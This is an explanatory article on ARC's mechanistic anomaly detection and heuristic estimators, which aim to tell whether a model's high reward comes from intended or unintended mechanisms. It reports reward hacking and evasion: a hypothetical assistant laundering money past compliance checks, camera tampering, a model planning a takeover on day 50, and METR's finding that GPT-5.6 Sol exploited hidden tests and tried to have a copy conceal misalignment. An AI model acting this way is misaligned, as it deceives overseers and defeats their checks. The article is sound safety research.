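# Detecting when a model's high reward arises for unintended reasons

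## What it means to earn reward for an unintended reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to check why an AI model did well. It compares the computation inside the model with the computation behind results that people already trust. Eric Neyman, a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the need for such a check with a financial assistant, a neural network that trades stocks, moves money between bank accounts and pays taxes. An automatic process checks its actions for legal compliance, then gives it a high score if it has made a profit. The assistant can get that score by trading well, or by laundering money and covering its tracks so thoroughly that the compliance check finds nothing wrong.

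In machine learning, a reward is the score that a scoring process gives to a model's output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring process is often a separate learned network, called a reward model. The money laundering in this story is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Training on the reward alone does not discourage reward hacking, because the reward goes up whether or not the designers intended the behaviour.

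Now call the assistant $N$ and its reward model $R$, and let $D$ be a distribution of situations in which the assistant earns its profits honestly. In a situation $x$ the assistant produces the output $N(x)$ and receives the reward $R(x, N(x))$. Suppose that its average reward over $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[R(x, N(x))\right],$$

is high. A new situation $x^*$ arrives from outside $D$, and $R(x^*, N(x^*))$ is high as well. Did $N$ get high reward on $x^*$ for the same reasons that it got high reward on $D$, or for a different reason?

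Situations drawn from $D$ make up the trusted set, the inputs on which people believe the model earns its reward for the intended reasons. This set-up is attractive because the designers need no example or description of money laundering, only plenty of examples of honest trading. But if laundering has slipped into the trusted set, it counts as one of the normal reasons for reward, and even a detector that works perfectly won't flag it.

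Paul Christiano described the general problem in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), which presents joint work with his colleague Mark Xu. His version is a little broader than Neyman's. It starts with any real-valued function $f$ that combines a model with some property of its output, and a training set on which $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation in training, and how much comes from new ones. The answer can be a matter of degree, since a trading profit, for example, might come mostly from skill and in small part from fraud.

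*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives a more recent formulation, in which a defender receives a finished model. The defender has the weights and a trusted set of inputs with their outputs, but knows nothing about the training process or data. This definition no longer involves reward and applies to any kind of output. The defender wants to know whether the output arises from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

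All of these definitions rely on the word "reason" or something close to it, and the word is ambiguous. The developers' training explains why the assistant makes money, but it explains the laundering equally well, so it doesn't help identify unintended reasons. ARC wants an explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its weights and the properties of its inputs, without reference to its training history. A mechanism, in this sense, is the part of a model's internal computation that produces a given behaviour, and it need not involve anything like a motive. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the fact or because it has the fact but predicts that the character would not. The text could be identical in both cases. Christiano lists several similar pairs as practice problems for detectors, and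 most of them have nothing to do with deception. He also conceded that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and named finding one as a main aim of the research.

### Why the outputs may not settle it

An alternative to looking inside a model is to observe its behavior more closely. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's approach, describes a well-known case in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at a different angle would fix that, because the arm cannot get in front of both at once. Many people expect improvements of this sort, such as better protocols or AI assistants for the human overseers, to be enough even for very advanced systems. Neyman has some sympathy for this view but thinks such improvements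 are far from guaranteed to be enough, because a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit any remaining loopholes.

Neyman argues that a good overseer will already have lowered the reward for anything it can recognise as cheating from its observations. The hacks that still earn high reward are then the ones that those observations can't distinguish from honest work. He says this follows "almost by assumption", and it does for an overseer that has used everything it can see. Actual overseers fall well short of that. A reward model evaluates each output in one quick pass, and someone reading the same record more slowly may well spot what it missed. The argument describes a limit that oversight approaches as models get better at finding loopholes, and how close today's systems are to that limit is an empirical question.

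Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. A machine-learning system is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which somebody tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay, but the predicted footage is the same in both cases. The wider problem is to find out what a model has inferred about the world beyond what it outputs. ARC calls this eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" of the title.

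ARC proposes to treat the diamond's staying in place as the normal reason it appears on camera, and to check whether that reason still applies to each new prediction. Normally the image stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still stays the same, but now because the robber studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. Christiano argues that the normal explanation fails even if the replica is correct down to the position of each atom. Atoms in a diamond ordinarily stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace. He finds it plausible that if a robber could act so that the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, the robber would not have stolen it.

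Sensor tampering means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. It defeats any check that consists of reading the measurements, no matter how many sensors there are. In a 2023 interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast, Xu imagines an AI that has killed everyone and taken over every camera and heartbeat monitor, so that even a lone survivor with access to every sensor ever made could not learn what had happened.

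The remaining place to look is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. Neyman's intuition is that these should differ systematically between a model that is completing a task and a model that is working out how to fool its overseer, though this could fail in a particular model. Even if it holds, a detector needs a way to tell which differences matter, since activations also change for harmless reasons whenever the input does. A detector may look for unusual activations. Or it may compute features from them, quantities that help to describe or explain the behaviour (Neyman's example is the product of three activations), and test whether the features that account for high reward on the trusted set also predict it on the new input. A heuristic estimator would make that prediction, but this algorithm so far exists only as a proposal.

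### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection is an old industrial technique, which Xu explains to Filan using the example of a widget factory. Nobody can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures every widget and holds back any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. One could hold back a model's unusual inputs in the same way. ARC wants a different check because, as it points out, a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

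Suppose a model has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is an outlier, but if the model adds the numbers with its usual algorithm, Xu would not want a detector to flag it.

The innocuous input is more worrying. Filan asks Xu about a model that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. Xu supposes that training ends on day 40 and deployment runs to day 60. Only the date triggers the change. Filan doubts that day 50 would count as a mechanistic anomaly, because the model is following the same plan it has had since day 1. Xu replies that any accurate explanation of why the model behaved well in training would have to include the fact that its check for whether the day is earlier than 50 always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer covers what the model is doing and the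 detector should raise a flag, even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do.

Xu admits that this reply has a drawback. Many things are constant in training and harmless when they change. If every date a model saw in training fell before 2023, its first encounter with the year 2024 breaks a constant just as day 50 does. Describing mechanisms more broadly would address this. A model that works as a journalist and encounters its first coup should pass if it reports the coup as it reports everything else, and should not pass if it starts making things up. But Filan points out that a broad enough description also covers a model that waits for its chance to take over, because "play nice until a takeover would succeed" is also a single method that the model follows throughout. Xu calls this "an extremely valid objection". Whether two behaviours share a mechanism depends on how finely one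 describes the mechanism, and neither the formal problem statement nor the everyday meaning of "reason" determines the right level of detail.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a legitimate success, or it can miss a reward hack. In Christiano's example of a false alarm, nobody tried to rob the vault during training, so a clever defence against the first robber is a novel reason for the diamond to be safe, and a detector may treat it with the same suspicion as a tampered camera. Xu is more hopeful about inputs that keep coming from the training distribution. Given a million clean samples, a detector can flag every mechanism it has never seen and still raise false alarms at a rate of only about one in a million, because any much more common mechanism would already have appeared in the samples. That rate is no longer assured once the world changes, as it will while a model is in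 use.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random anomalous case a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The measure is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't reflect how rare the anomalies are. If one output in 10,000 is a reward hack, even a detector that catches 90% of hacks and flags only 1% of honest outputs would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every hack it caught.

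### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking already makes it harder to find out what current models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source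 code that contained the expected answer.

METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, and this gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes moves the estimate beyond 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates into nearly seven full-time working weeks. Throwing the attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

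A score on METR's tasks is not a training reward, but it raises the same question about how a model got a good result. A perfect detector would have helped METR only in part. It would have confirmed that the runs METR took for honest were honest, which matters a lot when the estimate varies so widely. It would not have shown how the model would have done on the other tasks if it had attempted them properly, and much of the gap between 11 hours and 270 comes from having to score those tasks anyway.

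METR caught this cheating without any detector of the kind Christiano proposed, and the misbehaviour was fairly overt. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

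Visible cheating has since become rare in some models. Later in 2026 the testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The likely explanation is that some developers have got better at training models not to cheat, and the reported results show no sign of concealment. However, a model that had learned to hide its hacks from the graders would also have a low rate. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot distinguish these explanations, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

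## Predicting reward from an explanation of training behaviour

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity with confidence even when they cannot prove much about it. For example, about one in a billion integers near $e^{10^9}$ is prime, so a trillion consecutive integers starting there should contain roughly 1,000 primes. Fewer than 500 or more than 2,000 would be very surprising, although proving that the count lies in this range might take an infeasible amount of computation. This kind of heuristic argument gives a best guess, which may change when somebody notices another pattern.

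A heuristic estimator, an idea ARC introduced in 2022, is a hypothetical algorithm that would produce numerical estimates from such arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, write $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$ for its estimate of a mathematical expression $Y$, given a formal argument $\pi$ about $Y$. They compare the estimator to a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a purported proof of a statement but doesn't search for proofs. $\mathbb{G}$ would likewise combine the arguments it receives without looking for others, and its estimate would be only as good as those arguments.

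Their running example is a sum of 20 digits. Write out the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, take the sixth digit after the decimal point of each, and add them up:

$$Y = \sum_{n=101}^{120} d_6(\sqrt{n}).$$

With no arguments to go on, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so

$$\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \emptyset) = 20 \times 4.5 = 90.$$

Now let $\pi_{101}$ be a proof that the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5. Only that digit's contribution changes:

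$$\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_{101}) = 5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5.$$

A proof that the next digit is 4 brings the estimate back to 90, and all 20 proofs together bring it to the true value, 78. A computer could calculate that sum instantly, but the estimator uses only what its arguments establish, so its estimate shows how much of the answer those arguments account for.

### Neyman's reward test

Neyman applies this idea to the financial assistant, where the quantity to estimate is the reward $R(x, N(x))$. This is still a mathematical expression, though an enormous one. Features $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m$ replace the digit proofs.

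The test begins with the trusted distribution $D$, on which the assistant's average reward is high. One looks for features that make the estimate

$$\mathbb{G}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[R(x, N(x))] \mid \varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m\right)$$

high as well. These features then amount to an explanation of why the assistant does well on the trusted set. When it gets high reward in a new situation $x^*$, the same features go into a new estimate,

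$$\mathbb{G}\left(R(x^*, N(x^*)) \mid \varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m\right).$$

If the predicted reward is also high, the reasons behind the trusted successes are enough to explain the new one. If it is low, the features omit whatever produced the reward, and the test flags $x^*$ as anomalous.

Running the model and the reward model on $x^*$ gives the actual reward exactly, so $\mathbb{G}$ is not needed for that. A gap between the actual reward and the estimate from $\mathbb{G}$ is evidence that the reward arose for unintended reasons. Suppose the features describe how the assistant's market forecasts lead to profitable trades. In a situation where the assistant launders money, an estimate based on these features would include only the profit its forecasts would have earned, leaving the rest of the reward unexplained.

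Neyman illustrates the behaviour he wants with a circuit small enough to understand completely. It takes three positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if

$$\max(a, b) = \max(b, c)$$

and 0 otherwise. It can output 1 because $b$ is at least as large as both of the others, in which case both maxima equal $b$. It can also output 1 because $a$ and $c$ happen to be equal. If the integers run from 1 to 100, there are a million possible inputs. The usual reason covers 338,350 of them, or about 33.8%. The coincidence, $a = c > b$, covers another 4,950, or about 0.5%.

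Let $\pi$ be a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. Given only $\pi$, a good estimator should behave as follows.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | Circuit's output | Estimate given $\pi$ | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7, 5) | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| (9, 4, 9) | 1 | Close to 0 | Flagged |
| (9, 4, 8) | 0 | Close to 0 | No high output to explain |

The proof settles the case of (3, 7, 5) but does not cover (9, 4, 9). The circuit outputs 1 on only about 0.7% of the inputs the proof does not cover, so an estimate near zero is reasonable for (9, 4, 9), even though anyone looking at the numbers can see that $a$ equals $c$.

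The example also shows that the result depends heavily on how complete the explanation is. If $D$ consists of all million inputs, the circuit outputs 1 on 34.3% of them, and $\pi$ accounts for all but half a percentage point of that. An explanation required to match the average exactly would have to include the coincidence $a = c$, and then (9, 4, 9) would pass. Neyman asks only that the estimated average be "appropriately large", without giving a number. For the circuit, a threshold of 33% would work. For a real model, where nobody knows how often the suspect mechanism occurs in the trusted data, it is hard to see how anyone would choose one.

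Neyman suggests a refinement for use once $x^*$ is known. Starting from the features already found, one can adjust them further, looking for a set that still makes the estimated average on $D$ high but makes the estimate on $x^*$ low. If any such set exists, the test flags $x^*$. For (9, 4, 9) this would work even if the original explanation had included the coincidence, because dropping it barely changes the average. (An explanation with some of its mechanisms left out is a sub-explanation.)

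Neyman warns that pushing this search too far could lead the test to flag every input. In the circuit example, one could replace $\pi$ with a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, except on the input (3, 7, 5). The new proof is valid and covers 338,349 inputs instead of 338,350, but (3, 7, 5) now looks anomalous. The same change could make any other honest input look anomalous. To be usable, the refinement would need a rule that permits dropping a whole mechanism but forbids excluding a single input, and Neyman does not offer one.

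### What the estimator must satisfy

The test depends on $\mathbb{G}$, and nobody has built a $\mathbb{G}$ that works as intended on real networks. ARC has instead tried to identify the properties such an estimator should have. The simplest is linearity, which means that for any set of arguments $\Pi$, the estimate of a weighted sum of expressions must equal the same weighted sum of the estimates of the individual expressions.

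The digits example relies on linearity when it adds up separate estimates for separate digits. The reward test uses linearity to connect the trusted set to individual inputs. Average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in individual situations, so the estimate of the average must equal the average of the estimates. Features that explain the assistant's success on $D$ must therefore predict high reward on typical members of $D$, at least on average.

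$\mathbb{G}$ must also respect proofs, meaning that anyone with a proof that $Y \geq 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $Y$ from falling below zero, whatever other arguments $\mathbb{G}$ receives. Neyman wants this property because it requires the language of features to be able to express any proof, and such a language could presumably also express the messier facts that explain a neural network. He doesn't expect the network's features to be proofs themselves.

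Christiano and colleagues add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the available arguments already suggested that an estimate was too low, the estimator should have raised it. One formal version, which they call iterated estimation, says that for any smaller set of arguments $\Pi' \subseteq \Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\left(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\right) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

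For example, before anyone supplies the proof about $\sqrt{101}$, the best guess for the later estimate is the current value, 90. The estimate will rise to 90.5, but nothing in the starting information could have revealed the direction of the change. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's error be uncorrelated with its own estimates of other quantities. If they were correlated, adding a suitable multiple of the other estimate would give a better answer. A reward test with predictable errors would be a poor detector because it would underestimate the reward on some recognisable type of honest input and raise a false alarm whenever that type appeared.

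These properties are hard to combine. A circuit that outputs only 0 or 1 has an average output between 0 and 1, so the estimate should ideally stay in that range. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can guarantee this together with linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a logical formula. Most computer scientists think PP contains problems outside P.

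The proof gives the estimator enough partial information that it would have to count. It uses a logical formula with $k$ clauses, each of which involves three true-or-false variables and fails on exactly one of their eight joint settings. The random input includes the choice of failing setting for each clause as well as the variables. Each clause then holds with probability 7/8, independently of the others, so the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula is exactly $(7/8)^k$. One short proof establishes this average, and another $8k$ short proofs establish that the formula outputs 0 if a given clause fails in a given way.

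Suppose an estimator with the three properties receives all of these. By linearity, its estimates over all inputs on which a particular clause fails in a particular way must average to zero. None of them can be negative, so each one is zero. On the inputs that satisfy the formula, each estimate is at most 1. But the overall average must be $(7/8)^k$, the true fraction, which is possible only if each of those estimates is exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input. Linearity then makes it right about the fraction of variable settings that satisfy any particular formula, so a program could use it to count satisfying settings quickly, which would imply P = PP.

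Without the limits of 0 and 1, the reward test can flag more honest successes. If rewards and estimates both lie in that range and the estimates average 0.9 on the trusted set, at most a fifth of the trusted inputs can have an estimate below 0.5. Without the limits, half of the inputs might have an estimate of 1.8 and the other half an estimate of 0, still averaging 0.9, and the test would flag every honest success in the second half.

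Neyman describes an efficient algorithm that, without the limits, achieves linearity and comes as close as desired to respecting proofs. It collects all the linear constraints that the arguments impose and picks a set of estimates that fits them, but the choice among the many sets that fit is arbitrary. Picking the centre of the permitted region is less arbitrary, but it lets irrelevant additions change the estimates. For three circuits about which nothing is known, the centre gives each an estimated average of 1/2. Adding a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three of the others do, along with the constraints that always hold between it and them, moves the estimate for each of the original three to 14/25, even though the addition contains no information about them. A detector that worked this way could change its verdict on a trade after being given a true but irrelevant fact.

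Christiano and colleagues ran into a different obstacle when they tried to make "unpredictable errors" precise. Iterated estimation requires $\mathbb{G}$ to estimate its own output, which is awkward to reason about, and an estimator could satisfy it trivially by treating such expressions as a special case. So they also studied accuracy over a known distribution of problems. An estimator $f$ is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if its error is uncorrelated with $X$ over that distribution:

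$$\mathbb{E}_Y\left[(Y - f(Y))\,X\right] = 0.$$

They tried this on the expected product of several jointly normal variables, which are bell-curve quantities that may be correlated. When the means are zero, the exact answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing up the variables, which has 945 terms for 10 variables and more than 650 million for 20. They show that an estimator can be hard to compute even if it only has to be accurate with respect to a few simple predictors. Computing an accurate linear estimator, which takes a weighted sum of the predictors, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the settings that satisfy a logical formula. They conjecture that every accurate estimator for this problem is intractable. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, and they leave the general case open.

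Both hardness results concern algorithms that must succeed on every problem of a given form, so they don't rule out an estimator that works well on the networks that training produces. But they mean that ARC can't get its estimator by listing every reasonable requirement and looking for an efficient algorithm that meets them all.

### Where the explanation would come from

Even a perfect $\mathbb{G}$ would be useless without features to give it, and finding arguments about an arbitrary computation is in general as hard as finding proofs. Neyman hopes that neural networks are a special case because they start with random weights and gradient descent improves them through many small adjustments. Perhaps gradient descent could build the explanation at the same time, adjusting the features to predict the network's behaviour while the network learns.

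ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this hope more precisely as a conjecture. A training algorithm $T$ uses a string of random bits $s$ to produce the weights $T(s)$. The conjecture is that for every such algorithm there is an explaining algorithm $E$, which uses the same random bits to produce an explanation $E(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time needed to produce a model would double, which ARC regards as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because only the estimator would need to use it.

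An explainer may also have to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal it in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one ARC researcher, describes a plan to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. The plan would not help in the functional-attribution version of the problem, where the defender receives only a finished model.

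Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, instead treats an explanation as a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what. Researchers test the hypothesis by replacing internal activations with activations from other inputs that it treats as equivalent, then checking whether the network still performs as well on average. If performance falls sharply, the original activations carried information that the hypothesis left out.

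On the max circuit, the hypothesis might be that the output depends only on whether $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. The circuit has no learned activations, but one can scrub its inputs instead. Replacing (3, 7, 5) with a random input that has $b$ largest, say (20, 60, 41), still gives 1. Replacing (9, 4, 9) with a random input in which $b$ is smaller than at least one of the others gives 1 only about 0.7% of the time. This is the same result that a heuristic estimator gives when provided with $\pi$, and it requires no new mathematics. However, somebody has to propose the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing also tests it by running the network on samples, so a mechanism too rare to appear in them would not affect the score.

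*Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the programme into two bets, that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation and that these explanations can be found. Christiano, ARC's executive director, regards the second as the likely bottleneck. He thinks the first is very likely true, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually understood surprising experimental results. Machine learning currently looks like an exception. Anybody can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given type of maths problem, but nobody can deduce that rate from the model's weights. Christiano attributes this to the models' size and expects them to be explicable in principle.

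His riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have explained by hand the phenomena they found by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it has found. He gives this less than even odds. The historical record supports it only loosely, since mathematicians have sometimes taken decades to understand a pattern that was easy to notice. The ARC overview says the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

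### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on estimating a network's average output from its weights. This is the first estimate that Neyman's test requires, because the average reward on $D$ is the average output of running the assistant and then the reward model. The usual way to estimate such an average is to run the network on random inputs and take the mean of the outputs. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output.

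ARC took this as its standard. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every network architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ that does at least as well as sampling in about the same time, if it receives the weights $\theta$ and a suitable explanation $\pi$:

$$\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

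As written, this has a loophole, because $\pi$ could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network an extra random input that the explanation's writer can't see, and by requiring the estimates to be good on average over that input's values.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not formally define. Roughly, it must never extrapolate from inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a simple argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with $n$-bit inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give $100/2^n$, counting only the inputs it had checked. This caution is appropriate for a model that may behave well only on the inputs people are likely to test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

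The caution could also help with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and about three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

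ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in existing models. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare event, beat both. ARC's Jacob Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

By late 2025 ARC had a method that competed with sampling at estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the chosen side of every one of several random planes through the origin. This equals the chance that a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. The method takes the planes one at a time and maintains a polynomial that approximates the answer so far. Variants estimate the permanents of random matrices and how often random logical formulas hold. ARC has since described a fairly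 general family of methods for estimating averages of random products, a class that includes several of these problems.

The main result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extended the approach to deeper networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The networks they studied had random weights and received normally distributed random inputs. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it.

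Their algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The cumulants of the input are known exactly. At each layer, the algorithm calculates how the weights transform the cumulants, then uses a polynomial approximation of the neurons' non-linear function to calculate how that function transforms them. It keeps only the cumulants up to some order $K$. Its output is the mean at the last layer.

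Much of the difficulty was in deciding which terms to drop. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small and shrinks with width, but the variance of a single neuron does not, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need more exact treatment. Wu and colleagues handled these terms separately and added a correction for odd values of $K$. With both adjustments, the error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ for large widths $n$, as their theory predicted. Without them, it no longer shrank with width. They also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor of $n$ when the required error is small enough.

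The experiments used networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with $K$ from 1 to 4. The reference value for each network came from sampling it about 17 billion times. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling with the same amount of compute by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling when $K$ reached 4. The theory implies that a wider network would restore the advantage, but matching sampling on much deeper or narrow networks is an open problem.

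The results on rare events are more directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last non-linear function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding it. With the compute needed to draw about 5,700 samples, the algorithm kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities as low as one in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would almost always have found no instances and estimated the probability as zero.

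These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling on actual hardware, because nobody has seriously optimised them. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

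ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also opened a public contest on the problem, with at least $100,000 in total prizes for its later rounds. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants receive the weights of a random network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average activation of every hidden neuron. They may use sampling, analyse the weights or combine the two, so the leaderboard will show which approach predicts best with the same budget.

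### How far this is from a working test

A network with 4 hidden layers of width 256 has about 330,000 weights, while Christiano speaks of models with trillions. The smaller network's weights are also random, which probably matters more than its size. A random network has no reasons for its behaviour beyond the statistics of its weights, so the estimators of 2026 don't need an explanation $\pi$. In a trained network, as ARC notes, particular high-order relationships between neurons can become important, and an algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants would miss them. The reasons for a model's reward would presumably be among those relationships.

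ARC has taken one step in this direction with networks that have a single, very wide hidden layer and in which only the output weights are trained. The relevant relationships can be written as tables of coefficients, and ARC believes it can learn those tables alongside the network. In 2025, it had not yet solved how to sum an infinite series of terms built from the tables without brute force. For larger networks, its leading idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution and use that distribution as the explanation. ARC compares the whole project to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation after each small step of training, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

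Real inputs are a further problem, because nobody has a formula for the situations that a financial assistant will meet. ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples because nature, unlike a model, has not been optimised to look good to human overseers. It would use the samples to build a statistical description of the inputs and would still analyse the model mechanistically, but it has spent little time on the details. Any explanation of high reward would also have to cover the reward model along with the assistant. Wu and colleagues can handle a score that is a simple formula applied to the output, but a learned reward model is another trained network.

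If all of this succeeded, it would provide a way to compute the estimate of average reward on the trusted set. ARC has published much less about the separate problem of comparing that estimate with a new input, though it has sketched how it would use such a comparison. Let $C(y)$ be 1 when an automatic checker judges a model's output $y$ to be catastrophic, and let $A(x)$ be 1 when the output on $x$ passes the checker for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise the average of the larger of the two, so that a model could no longer gain by fooling the checker in a novel way. The sketch assumes that the anomaly detector $A$ is already available.

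The ARC overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plans. Its author, who speaks only for himself, thinks a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it expects to be judged. He also writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he cannot explain how it would work, and that he doubts his colleagues can. Some of them remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include efficient, automatic explanations of trained models. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within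 6 to 12 months.

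## Separating normal reasons from suspect ones on a new input

The refined version of Neyman's reward test looks for a partial explanation that still predicts high reward on the trusted set but fails to predict it on the new input. Neyman left open how much of the trusted reward this explanation must still cover and what it may leave out. Christiano had proposed answers to both in a 2022 appendix to ARC's post on the diamond and the cameras.

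He starts by giving up the idea of a single normal reason. A messy model might contain a thousand different heuristics that each help explain why a diamond on camera keeps looking the same. Some of these reasons may be bad, and nobody can say which ones. Even if nobody tampered with a sensor in the training data, tampering may have had some small probability there, so the best explanation of the model's predictions would include it too.

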